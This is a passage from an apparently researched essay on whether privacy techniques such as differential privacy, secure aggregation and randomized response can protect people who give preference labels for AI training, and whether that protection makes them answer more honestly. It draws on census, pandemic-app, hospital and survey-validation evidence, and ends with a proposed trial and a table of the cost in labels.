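*SecP-Tuning* gives figures for RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. One ordinary training step under secret sharing took about ten minutes and moved 970 gigabytes between the parties. At that rate, 5,000 steps would take five weeks and move nearly five million gigabytes. The paper's own method is about 12 times faster, mainly because it trains only a short addition to the prompt and never computes gradients under encryption. Capano and colleagues found in tests that training entirely on encrypted data can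 be a thousand times slower than ordinary training. Federated learning was about ten times faster than encrypted training, but it reveals the combined update after every step.

Another approach is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it can't read. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) splits the work between a server, which does the multiplications with the model's public weights, and the data owner's computer, which does the steps that encryption handles badly. This could suit a hospital that wants to train on its own records, but if the data came from thousands of contributors, each would have to keep a computer running throughout the training. None of these projects trained a reward model on preference labels, and there seems to be no published example of this being done under encryption.

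Written comments are harder still because they can't be added together, so someone or something has to read them first. A contributor's phone can do this if a small model is good enough. Otherwise a TEE is the practical choice, since the program inside works on decrypted text and avoids most of the overhead of encryption. Cheu and colleagues are extending their system to graphics processors so that it can run models with more than 20 billion parameters, and Google has built sealed machines around its own AI chips for a service called Private AI Compute. A worker who explains in writing why she chose the first steps would then have only the seal to protect her, because no label reversal would hide her answer if the seal broke.

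## What census and health deployments have shown

The third premise is that these techniques have already worked at scale. Working could mean that outsiders can no longer recover individual records, that the statistics stay useful, or that people answer more truthfully. Deployments in national statistics, pandemic apps and phones provide real evidence on privacy and usefulness, but almost none on truthfulness. A government ban in June 2026 also affected the best-known deployment.

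### Rebuilding the 2010 census

Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person. The privacy researcher Desfontaines recounts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau relied mainly on swapping from 1990 to 2010. The Bureau randomly exchanged attributes between some records, then published tables of the result.

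Several tables together can narrow the possible residents of a block to a single combination, even if each table looks harmless alone. Suppose the published figures for a block show three residents with a mean age of 30, a median age of 24 and a maximum of 61. The ages add up to 90, so the third resident is a child of 5. The real tables give counts by age, sex and race instead of averages, but software can work out the residents of many blocks in much the same way.

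The Census Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own 2010 tables. In its first account of the experiment, 46% of the reconstructed records exactly matched a confidential record on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. By linking the reconstructed records to commercial data, the Bureau correctly named 52 million people, 17% of the population.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Bureau had no control group. Randomly invented residents will also match many real ones in a large block, and their simulation suggested that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches.

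John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and his colleagues answered this objection in a 2023 paper, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. Using 34 published tables, they found that an attacker could perfectly reconstruct every record in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, and verify the result. In those blocks, they examined 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. The attack inferred their answers with 95% accuracy, whereas guessing the block's most common answer would have been wrong every time. This refutes the objection for the people with the most to lose from exposure, but not for the original headline figures.

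Desfontaines writes that demographers have admitted to routinely reconstructing such records, and calls it an open secret that political operatives did the same to draw favourable voting districts. Removing names and publishing only totals would likewise give poor protection to people who provide preference labels if the totals were exact and numerous.

### The 2020 system and its epsilon

For the 2020 census the Bureau replaced swapping with central DP. Its method, the TopDown algorithm, has three main steps:

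1. It counts people by characteristics such as age group and race at every level, from the whole country through states and counties to single blocks, and adds random noise to the counts.
2. Starting from the top, it adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative and the smaller areas add up to the larger ones.
3. Throughout, it holds a few figures at their true values, including each state's total population and the number of housing units in each block.

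The Bureau set a total epsilon of 19.61 for the data used to redraw voting districts, made up of 17.14 for tables about people and 2.47 for tables about housing. Earlier test releases used totals of 4.5 and 12.2, and the Bureau raised the figure after data users complained about accuracy. An epsilon of 19.61 allows an observer's odds on a guess about someone to change by a factor of about 330 million. This is a worst case that adds up the possible leakage from every table and every geographic level, but it means the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

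The evidence that the system protected anyone therefore comes from testing it against attacks. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 records and found that it defended against their reconstruction attack, while heavier swapping with similar accuracy did not. According to Desfontaines, the Bureau chose DP because it kept the data more useful than the other options that stopped the attack, and set the parameters to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of privacy. The 2020 census is therefore a good precedent for calibrated noise but a poor one for the epsilon values below 1 that the literature recommends.

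People long disputed whether the statistics were still useful. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public, reports that early tests alarmed many data users and that Alabama sued to stop the new system. The case ended without a ruling against the Bureau, and states drew their district maps from the noisy data. The state totals used to divide seats in Congress contained no noise.

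In the best independent measurement, *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024), Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that the finished 2020-style data were about as accurate as swapped data. The errors from either method were generally no larger than the census's other errors, such as missing people, though they could be substantial in places with few residents. The raw noisy counts, before the second step, were too noisy to use directly.

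Much of the anger came from users discovering that census data had always contained noise. The Bureau had kept its swapping rate secret, so nobody outside could account for the error that swapping introduced. With differential privacy, it could publish the size of the noise, because knowing it doesn't help an attacker. According to Desfontaines, the numbers became less accurate and the inaccuracies became impossible to ignore.

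The 2020 US census doesn't show whether differential privacy makes people answer more candidly. The Census Bureau collected responses in 2020 but didn't set epsilon, the privacy-loss parameter, until June 2021, so the value it chose can't have reassured residents when they responded.

### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the use of noise (random values added to the data) in new products. Its order DAO 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), covers everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release. The agencies must prefer "coarsening", which means rounding, grouping or reporting ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

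The ban covers more than differential privacy. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, the Census Bureau also counts synthetic data and record swapping, the method that differential privacy replaced, as noise. The Bureau will still allow random subsampling and random rounding up or down, according to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026). Earlier releases will not change.

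The Bureau attributes the change to concerns that noise makes statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and says that accurate information now has top priority. At a statistics conference in Boston on 2 August, its leaders added that noise is hard to explain to users. They also argued that coarsening is more visible, so people can allow for its effects (Hart, 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence, but did not respond when asked for examples. Jarosz and colleagues heard anecdotes supporting the change at the conference, but no robust research.

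The argument about visibility has some merit. When the Bureau reports a town's population as "1,200 to 1,299", readers can see that the figure is approximate, but a noisy count of 1,251 looks exact even though it is wrong. A manager who treats every randomised "yes" as a true admission makes the same mistake as a mayor who treats the noisy count as exact.

Coarse figures can be less accurate than noisy ones. APDU, an association of public data users, points out in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. Ordinary rounding also lacks DP's guarantee. If a collector rounds its evening vote counts to the nearest ten, a single new vote that raises the true count from 404 to 405 raises the published figure from 400 to 410 and reveals the new voter.

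Abowd expects the ban to remove so much detail from redistricting data that most mapmakers would find them unusable. Jarosz told NPR that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Abowd led the move to DP and Jarosz is vice-president of APDU. But APDU says that even critics of the 2020 methods have expressed deep concern about the order.

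Other objections concern how the department issued the order. It took effect immediately, without public comment, which Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls highly unusual. Brookings' *What’s the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether enough technical evidence supported the order.

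### A policy choice, and what it leaves open

Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the Boston session, said that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality "is inherently a policy decision". Several people in the audience accepted that ministers and officials may put accuracy first, but replied that choosing a method to achieve it is a technical matter. Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a data policy non-profit, said from the floor that the Bureau had long presented its choice of epsilon as technical, when it was a decision about how much risk people should bear. A company that sets epsilon for its annotators is also deciding how much risk they should bear.

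The order contains no finding that DP failed to protect anyone. The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said that its reading of the confidentiality law has not changed and that the law forbids publishing data from which someone could reconstruct and identify records. The government has therefore removed DP but kept the requirement that led to it. It has not yet announced a method for measuring the remaining risk.

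The early effects have been milder than some critics feared, at least in larger places. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a date for the 2025 one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its yearly survey of topics such as income, housing and health insurance. A month later, The Census Project (2026) urged the Commerce Department in a coalition letter to resolve the delay. The Bureau released the estimates on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the new tables with those from the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of lost data.

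That comparison could not test the main fear, because the one-year estimates cover only areas with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few tables. The five-year estimates cover much smaller places. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the next set in January 2027. That set will provide only a partial test, because four of its five years of data come from before the ban. Jarosz and colleagues expect the 2029 five-year estimates to be the first produced entirely without noise.

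A better test should come in mid-2027, when the Bureau plans to publish a demonstration product for the 2030 census. It will include a simulated version of the unprotected records, so outside researchers can measure how accurate the proposed tables are and how vulnerable they are to attack. In the dispute over the 2020 system, outsiders had to compare noisy figures with 2010 tables that swapping had already altered. Public comments on the new product will inform decisions in 2028, and a new administration could still revoke the order before the census.

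Two side effects of the order matter for preference feedback. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents cite the order as a reason to drop questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census form. If so, losing a way to protect answers has become an argument for not asking the questions. The second side effect concerns about a dozen states that supply employment records to the Bureau under agreements that require noise. The Bureau will keep adding noise to the resulting statistics until it renegotiates those agreements. The states could insist on protection because they can withhold their data, but an individual annotator lacks that bargaining power.

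### Warnings on phones

During the COVID-19 pandemic, phones used Bluetooth to record which other phones had been nearby and warned their owners if someone carrying one of those phones later tested positive. Health authorities needed to know whether the warnings worked, but a list of recipients would have exposed people's contacts and perhaps their infections. *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics*, a 2021 white paper from Apple and Google, described the companies' solution.

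Only phones whose owners had agreed took part. Each phone encoded its answer as a row of zeros with a single 1. If the question was whether the owner had opened a warning, the positions in the row might stand for "no warning", "warning ignored" and "warning opened". The phone then flipped each entry with a small probability and split the row into two secret shares. It sent one to a server run by the Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind the web-security service Let's Encrypt, and the other to a server run by the US National Cancer Institute. The servers checked a cryptographic proof that the row contained only permitted values, added up their shares, and passed on totals for the health authorities.

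Each of the two protections makes up for a weakness in the other. Suppose each phone flips each entry with 2% probability. The local epsilon is then about 7.8, which would give very little protection if the two operators pooled their shares. As long as they don't, nobody sees any individual row, and the flips from 100,000 phones add enough randomness to hide one person in the totals. After correcting for the flips, each total would still typically be off by only about 46 phones.

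The arrangement let a health department see how many phones had displayed a warning and how many owners had opened it, without giving anyone individual records. It is the closest thing to a working model for collecting feedback through two independent organisations. But the phones logged these events automatically, and owners didn't have to admit anything, so even if the system worked perfectly, it would not show that this kind of protection makes people more honest.

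### Twenty hospitals and one model

In *Federated Learning for Predicting Clinical Outcomes in Patients with COVID-19* (2021), Ittai Dayan and colleagues trained a model across 20 institutions around the world to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. They used federated learning, so each institution kept its own chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results and shared only model updates.

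The researchers scored the model by how often it ranked a patient who went on to need more oxygen above one who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averaged above 0.92 for predictions 24 and 72 hours ahead. The shared model's average score across the sites was 16% higher than that of models each site trained alone, and it generalized 38% better to other hospitals' patients.

This is strong evidence that a model can be trained successfully while records stay at each hospital. It is weaker evidence of privacy, because model updates can leak information about the records and the main results came without a differential privacy guarantee for patients. Hospitals also avoid handing over their files, but each one still sees everything about its own patients. Similarly, a federation of labelling firms would not help an annotator who fears her employer, because the employer would still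 see her responses.

### Apple's search for the closest message

Consumer technology offers the nearest precedent to preference feedback. In April 2025 Apple published *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, which describes how it improves features such as email summaries without collecting emails:

1. Apple generates many synthetic messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis.
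2. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length, and sends these to phones whose owners share analytics with the company.
3. Each phone compares them with a few recent emails and picks the synthetic message that is closest.
4. The phone reports its pick with noise added. Apple learns which messages phones pick most often and uses these to produce training or test data.

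Formally, this is a choice from a shared list, like a preference label with many options. It also avoids label privacy's weakness with sensitive prompts, because the sensitive text never leaves the phone and everything on the list is synthetic. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the idea closer still to preference training. It used private feedback on how well synthetic texts matched people's own texts to form winning and losing examples, and trained a model on these pairs with DPO.

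The method suits a company that can collect reports from a very large number of phones. Suppose each phone picks from a list of 1,000 messages and uses randomized response with an epsilon of 4. It would report its true pick only about 5% of the time. If 1% of phones pick a given message, the estimate of that share would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 phones, which is too large to detect the message. With 100,000 phones, the standard error would fall to 0.24 points, which is small enough to detect it. Few collectors of preference labels can show the same list to 100,000 people.

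Apple's earlier system protected each item as intended, but Apple let it run so often that a person's total privacy loss could become large. Jun Tang and colleagues reverse-engineered the differential privacy software on Mac computers in their 2017 paper, *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. Each item a computer sent had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day and renewed that allowance daily, so someone who took part for a month could reach an epsilon of 480.

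As with the pandemic app, the phone reports automatically. It measures similarity, so its owner neither judges the messages nor has a chance to misreport. A popular pick shows only that people write many emails like it, whereas a preference label is supposed to show that an answer is good.

### Where the comparison with preference labels breaks down

The census and the pandemic app produce counts. Thousands of people answer the same question, so the noise largely averages out. In preference training, a comparison may have only one label, and the model has to learn from patterns across comparisons with different text. The hospitals did train a model, but they used objective records and did not add that noise. Google's keyboard model, with its user-level epsilon of about 7, is better evidence that training can work under DP, but it learned to predict what people type, not which answer they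 think is right.

Where noise is added matters just as much. The Census Bureau holds everyone's true answers and adds noise only on publication, which is why a department could switch the noise off with a two-page order. Last year America First Legal, a group co-founded by one of President Trump's senior advisers, sued over the Bureau's use of DP to try to force the release of new 2020 results. A court ruled that the claim came too late, but the records it concerned still exist. If a labelling firm receives only randomised labels, a new owner or government can stop the randomisation for future labels but cannot undo it for past ones. However, this approach, known as local DP, produces far more error than the census's method.

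US residents also have a legal duty to answer the census, and Bureau employees who disclose an answer face up to five years in prison. A worker who labels answers about unions has neither that duty nor that protection, so she can skip the question, leave the job or pick the answer her manager would like. A high response rate to a compulsory form is therefore weak evidence that adding noise to her answers would persuade her to stay and say what she thinks. Any trust residents have in the census may also come more from the criminal penalty than from the value of epsilon.

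A household fills in one short census form every ten years, whereas a feedback worker may give 200 labels in a week, many of them shaped by the same conviction. The US Census Bureau used an epsilon of 19.61 for each person's few answers and could still cite tests showing that reconstruction failed. If the same total were divided among a worker's 200 labels, the added noise would leave each true choice unchanged only 52% of the time.

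## Whether people answer more honestly when protected

Survey researchers have studied for decades whether protection makes people more candid, which the census and phone deployments could not show. They asked people about fraud, sex, drugs and votes under different degrees of privacy, and in a few studies they checked the answers against court files, benefit records or election results. Their work leaves little doubt that people distort sensitive answers when they feel exposed, but it gives much weaker support to the fourth premise, that formal protection stops this distortion.

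### Refusing, shading and clicking without reading

A preference label is honest if it records which answer the contributor thinks is better after reading both with reasonable care. Suppose a worker is asked to compare two answers on how to organise a union, one that gives first steps and one that says to talk to management. She can fail to give an honest label by skipping the comparison, by shading her choice (clicking "talk to management" when she prefers the first steps), or by clicking without reading.

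In the earlier example, one in ten pro-union workers hid her support, and the collector saw 36% support instead of 40%. If instead a fifth of all workers click at random, the collector sees 42%, because random clicks pull any result towards 50%. The pull is stronger for rare opinions, so one held by 5% of workers would appear to have 14% support. If stigmatised answers become more common after a collector adds protection, people may therefore have become more honest or more careless.

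Privacy also can't remove every reason to answer dishonestly. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, distinguish extrinsic threats, such as punishment, from intrinsic ones, such as damage to a person's self-image. A spinner helps only with extrinsic threats. A man who is uneasy about his drinking may choose the reassuring answer even if nobody will ever see his choice.

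### Answering with nobody watching

In 1995, researchers gave American boys and young men aged 15 to 19 the same questions in one of two ways. Most listened through headphones and pressed keys on a computer, while the rest filled in a paper form. Turner, Ku and colleagues, who published the results in *Science* in 1998, had assigned the 1,690 respondents to the two methods at random. Portner (1998), in *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior*, gives some of the percentages:

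| Behaviour reported | On computer | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sex with another male | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Crack cocaine in the past year | 6% | 3.3% |
| Carrying a gun in the past month | 12% | 8% |

No interviewer asked the questions aloud in either group. One of the researchers suggested to Portner that answers stored on a computer drive felt less likely to be read than answers on paper. The headphones also helped boys who read poorly. The researchers had no records to check the answers against, and some teenagers may boast about guns. But the two groups gave very similar answers about less stigmatised behaviour, so it is unlikely that using the computer just made people answer carelessly.

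Whether other people are nearby matters more than whether the questions are on a computer. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* found that 368 adolescents in St Paul, Minnesota, in 1996 admitted more on paper than on school computers. Among those using the computers, the pupils who sat closest to others admitted least. *Comparison of Audio Computer Assisted Self-Interview and Face-To-Face Interview Methods* found that men in Nigeria who have sex with men reported more on a computer than to an interviewer about several subjects. For example, 70% reported two or more recent male partners on the computer, compared with 54% face to face. Their answers about unprotected sex with a man were about the same either way.

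Most people who judge AI answers already sit alone at a screen, so collectors have probably had much of this benefit already. But being alone does not remove the fear of whoever reads the file later. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also cite evidence that the advantage of computers shrank over the years, and predict that news of organisations merging their files would erode trust further. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a survey that asked university graduates about poor results and checked their answers against the university's records. False denials were most common in telephone interviews, but remained common online.

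### Checking answers against the truth

Randomized response is supposed to deal with the fear that remains. Most studies of it assume what researchers call "more is better", that if people admit to more shoplifting with a spinner than without one, the higher figure must be closer to the truth. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled 32 such comparisons from before 2001. Randomized response did better by this standard on about three quarters of 226 questions, and its advantage was larger on more sensitive subjects.

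They also found six studies in which researchers knew the true answer for every person, mostly from official files. On average, 38% of people questioned with randomized response denied something that was true of them. The figure was 42% for face-to-face interviews, 46% for telephone interviews, 47% for written questionnaires and 62% for questioning by computer. The last three figures come from one study each, and the four-point gap between randomized response and face-to-face interviews could easily be due to chance. Five of the six studies compared randomized response with another method. Randomized response produced fewer false denials in three of them and more in two.

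The most encouraging of these is a Dutch study of benefit fraud by van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues, *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*. Everyone interviewed had already been caught, but the interviewers didn't know this. When asked directly, 75% denied the fraud in person and 81% denied it on a computer. Two versions of randomized response, a procedure designed to make lying unnecessary, reduced this to 51% and 54%. This is a large improvement among people who had a lot to lose by telling the truth, but more than half of them still lied.

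Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, conducted face-to-face interviews in a German city with 552 people who had been convicted of minor offences. Randomized response did not increase the share who admitted their conviction. Experienced interviewers got more truthful answers than inexperienced ones when they asked directly, but less truthful answers when they used randomized response, and it isn't clear why.

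### A secret ballot in Mississippi

Preference labels record opinions rather than facts about a person, such as fraud or convictions. The best validation study of an opinion used a secret ballot. In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before had found 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% of voters rejected it.

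For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) telephoned 2,655 people who, according to public records, had voted in that election. They chose 19 counties where opposition was higher than local politics would suggest, because they expected voters there to be especially reluctant to admit it. In those counties, 65.3% had voted no. When asked directly, 30% said they had voted no, 45% said yes, and 19% refused or said they didn't know. Among those who said yes or no, 40% therefore reported voting no, about 25 points below the actual share.

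For randomized response, 943 of these people tossed a coin where the interviewer couldn't see it. They said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted yes, and "no" otherwise. Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes". The coin accounts for 50 points, and the remaining 18.5 come from the half of the yes voters whose coin landed on tails. This implies that 37% voted yes and 63% voted no, within about two points of the official count. The share of people who declined to answer also fell, from 19% to 13%.

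Some of this accuracy may be luck. In a practice round, the interviewers asked people to say "yes" if the coin came up heads or if they had voted at all. Everyone had voted, so all of them should have said "yes", but about 8% said "no". If people made the same mistake on the real question, the corrected estimate would be about 51%. Rosenfeld and colleagues found no sign that counties with more of these mistakes had higher estimates of opposition, which counts against this explanation. Even 51% is much closer to the truth than 40%.

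The coin also gave less protection than it seemed to. The stigmatised answer was "no", and yes voters were never supposed to give it, so anyone who said "no" revealed her vote with certainty. The procedure therefore had no finite epsilon, and about half of the no voters had to expose themselves for it to work. Apparently most of them did. People seem to have responded to the feeling of privacy, or perhaps to the interviewer's effort, rather than to the mathematical guarantee.

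The same study suggests that a preference label may already be easier to give truthfully than an answer about oneself. In an "endorsement experiment", interviewers asked people for their opinion of the state's governor, and told half of them that the governor had campaigned for the amendment. Lower support for the governor in that half revealed opposition to the amendment without anyone having to state it. Fewer than 1% declined to answer, and the estimates had little bias, although they were imprecise. A worker who prefers the answer with the first steps can likewise say that it was clearer or better organised. So the 25-point gap in Mississippi is probably larger than the distortion in a typical preference label, but nobody knows by how much.

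### Dice games with online workers

Höglinger and Jann's own study is closer to paid annotation, because their respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each worker received a dollar for completing a survey and could win two more in a dice game. In one version, the worker secretly predicted a roll, watched the die, and then said whether the prediction had been right. Only one prediction in six should succeed, and the excess of claimed wins showed that about a quarter of people cheated.

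The survey later asked workers whether they had played honestly. The researchers randomly assigned 6,152 workers to a direct question or one of three protected ones. The first protected question used a forced-answer design. The second used the crosswise model, in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one match. The third used the unrelated-question design, in which the first digit of an acquaintance's house number determined whether the worker answered the sensitive question or a harmless one.

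| Method | Cheaters who admitted it | Honest players counted as cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10% | Practically none |
| Forced answer | 9% | Less than zero |
| Unrelated question | 15% | Practically none |
| Crosswise model | 28% | 10.7% |

The forced-answer method produced an impossible figure because some honest players refused to say "yes" when the instructions told them to. The crosswise model's estimate of the cheating rate, about 15%, was the closest to the true 25%, but only about 7 of those 15 points came from real cheaters. The other 8 came from honest people, and the method classified fewer workers correctly overall than a direct question did. Anyone relying on "more is better" would have wrongly concluded that the crosswise model worked best.

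In a second version of the game, the worker had to roll a six. The website could record the roll, and workers could easily guess this. Only about 5% of workers cheated, and about 70% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. No protected method did better. Höglinger and Jann suggest that some cheaters felt obliged to tell the truth because a lie could be caught, and that randomization gave them a safe way to lie.

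Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, confirmed the problem with false positives by asking about experiences that almost nobody has had. They surveyed 2,607 students in Germany and 3,203 people in Switzerland about Chagas disease, dengue fever and donated organs. The crosswise model estimated that up to 15% had these histories. List experiments, in which people report only how many items on a list apply to them, averaged close to the correct figure of zero. Lists have been less accurate in other studies, including one mentioned by Wolter and Diekmann that implied 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner with the prime minister of Singapore.

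People who rushed through the questionnaire caused part of the error. People who click at random in the crosswise model say "different" half the time, so the correction formula estimates that half of them have the sensitive trait. If a fifth of respondents do this, a disease that nobody has will appear to affect 10% of all respondents. The harmless questions also caused some of the error, because their answers did not always follow the expected probabilities.

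How far these failures apply to preference labels depends on their causes. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) found in a national telephone survey and eight internet surveys that many respondents couldn't or wouldn't follow the instructions. Software that reverses labels after an ordinary click removes the instructions, and therefore most of the confusion, but it can't remove distrust. De Schrijver (2012), in *Sample survey on sensitive topics*, compared two online versions of randomized response and found that people understood the forced-answer version better but had little trust in either.

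### When protection backfires

Even a contributor who trusts the software has some reason to lie. Randomization makes an honest answer less risky, but lying still makes the stigmatised answer less likely to be recorded. When Blume and colleagues tested their model of this choice in a laboratory, people told the truth significantly more often with randomization than without it.

Leslie John, Joachim Vosgerau and their colleagues documented respondents' fear that a forced "yes" will look like an admission. This fear also distorts the estimates, because some innocent people say "no" when told to say "yes". Suppose nobody has committed a certain offence, and a spinner randomly assigns a quarter of respondents to say "yes", a quarter to say "no" and half to answer truthfully. If everyone follows the instructions, 25% say "yes" and the estimate is zero. If a fifth of those told to say "yes" refuse,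 only 20% say it and the estimate is minus 10%. John and colleagues repeatedly got negative estimates, and in most of their experiments randomized response gave lower estimates than a direct question.

The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely presented it that way. This may explain why the coin worked in Mississippi, where the forced answer was the respectable one and nobody had to look guilty because of a coin toss. A collector could copy that design by reversing labels only when the result is the more acceptable answer. Opponents of unions would then never have a pro-union label on file, but every pro-union label on file would be genuine, so the workers who gave them would have no deniability.

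Deniability can also make people careless. In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) found that complete anonymity made reports less accurate. They warn that researchers have often treated a rise in embarrassing admissions under anonymity as a sign of honesty without checking whether the reports were accurate. According to a British Psychological Society article on the study, Lelkes and colleagues were careful about generalising. They were particularly concerned about students filling in questionnaires to meet a course requirement, who may take anonymity as permission to do a half-hearted job. Annotators paid per label have a similar temptation, and a collector that sees only randomised labels has fewer ways to notice careless work.

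An elaborate promise of privacy may create suspicion. A worker who reads "your employer cannot see this choice" above a question on unions learns that someone thought her employer might want to see it. In Mississippi, when people hesitated after being told to fetch a coin, the interviewers used a script to acknowledge that the request might seem strange and explain that the coin would keep their answers secret even from the interviewer. In pretests, this reduced the number of people who refused to answer.

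### What people think differential privacy does

If people's candour depends on how protected they feel, explaining the protection matters as much as adding noise to their answers. For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles surveyed people about what they expect from differential privacy. People cared about the kinds of leak it prevents, and were more willing to share their data when they thought such leaks were less likely. But the descriptions that companies and journalists use gave them haphazard expectations. *People want data privacy but don't always know what they're getting* (2020), the three researchers' Route Fifty article about this research, reports that 20% of respondents expected differential privacy to protect their data from lawful police searches.

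Those respondents would be right about local DP, which leaves the police only randomised labels to seize, but wrong about central DP. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users’ Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ordinary people could grasp this difference. Its four online experiments asked people to decide what to disclose to a health app. People understood more when the description explained the consequences, such as what would happen if someone hacked the company, than when it explained the process. With such descriptions, they were also, sensibly, more willing to share under local DP than under central DP.

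*Models Matter* likewise favours explanations that list consequences in a compact label, like the nutrition facts on a food packet. Explaining only the process did not give people accurate expectations, but adding a short explanation of the process to the list increased their trust.

None of this tells a contributor how strong the protection is. In *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues tested ways of explaining epsilon on 963 people. Explanations that gave odds worked better than sample outputs or a standard description that left epsilon out. For the worker comparing answers on unions, such an explanation might read: "If you choose the first steps, 73 out of 100 records will show that choice. If you choose the other answer, 27 out of 100 will show it anyway." People given information about epsilon were also more willing to share their data than those given the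 standard description, and their willingness fell as the protection weakened.

This is good news for collectors who worry that being open about epsilon will scare people away. It should also concern any collector that plans to use an epsilon of 8 and explain it honestly. But most of these experiments asked people what they would do in an imagined situation. *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025) also asked participants to imagine sharing text that software had rewritten to protect them, and to say how comfortable they would be. Willingness to share is also a measure of whether people would refuse, not of how honestly they would answer. Someone who agrees to give feedback because the explanation reassured her may still answer less than honestly.

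### A trial with preference labels

None of these researchers varied the privacy of people who were judging AI answers. Doing so would not be especially difficult. A collector could recruit workers whose employers had recently held a secret ballot on union recognition, include only those who voted, and assign them at random to one of three systems:

1. The collector files true labels under a worker number and promises confidentiality.
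2. Software on the worker's device randomises each label at an epsilon of 1, and the instructions give the odds.
3. The device splits each true label between two servers, one of which a workers' association runs, and the collector receives only totals.

Within each group, half the workers would get a full explanation of their system and the other half would get a one-line notice. This would help separate the effect of the protection from the effect of drawing attention to it.

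Everyone would judge pairs of answers, some about unions and some about harmless subjects such as recipes. A few pairs would include an answer with an obvious factual error, to measure carelessness once the researchers had corrected for the labels that the software reversed. Refusals are easy to count if the researchers include people who leave after reading the privacy notice. To measure whether people shade their answers, the researchers would also ask how they had voted in the ballot, using the same protection as for the labels, and compare the result with the official count. If a system brought the reported vote closer to the official count and raised support for the pro-union answers, without changing the recipe labels or increasing careless errors, greater honesty would be the best explanation.

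The main obstacle is the number of workers a study would need. If one in ten pro-union workers hides her preference under ordinary conditions, full honesty would raise the observed pro-union share from 36% to 40%. With one label from each worker, researchers would need about 2,300 workers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, if the protected system reports exact totals. With randomized response at an epsilon of 1, they would need about 6,800 per group. OpenAI's study of public opinion had about 1,000 participants in all. If researchers split that many people evenly between ordinary collection and randomized response, they could expect to detect an improvement only if more than a third of the pro-union workers had been hiding their preference.

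## Label quality: what the noise costs a trained model

The trial would need about three times as many workers under randomized response as under exact totals, and a collector that trains a model on randomized labels similarly needs more data. The fifth premise is that the protected labels still train good models. The experiments support this at an epsilon of about 1 per label, if the collector protects only the labels, corrects for the noise and has plenty of data.

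### The price in labels

Randomized response keeps each label with probability $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, which makes one randomised label worth $(2p-1)^2$ true ones. To learn as much as it would from true labels, a collector has to multiply their number by

$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2} = \left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)^2.$$

| Epsilon | Labels reversed | Labels that match 1,000 true ones, if people split evenly | The same, if 95% of people agree |
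|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 401,000 | 2,100,000 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 16,700 | 83,000 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4,700 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1,700 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1,080 | 1,400 |

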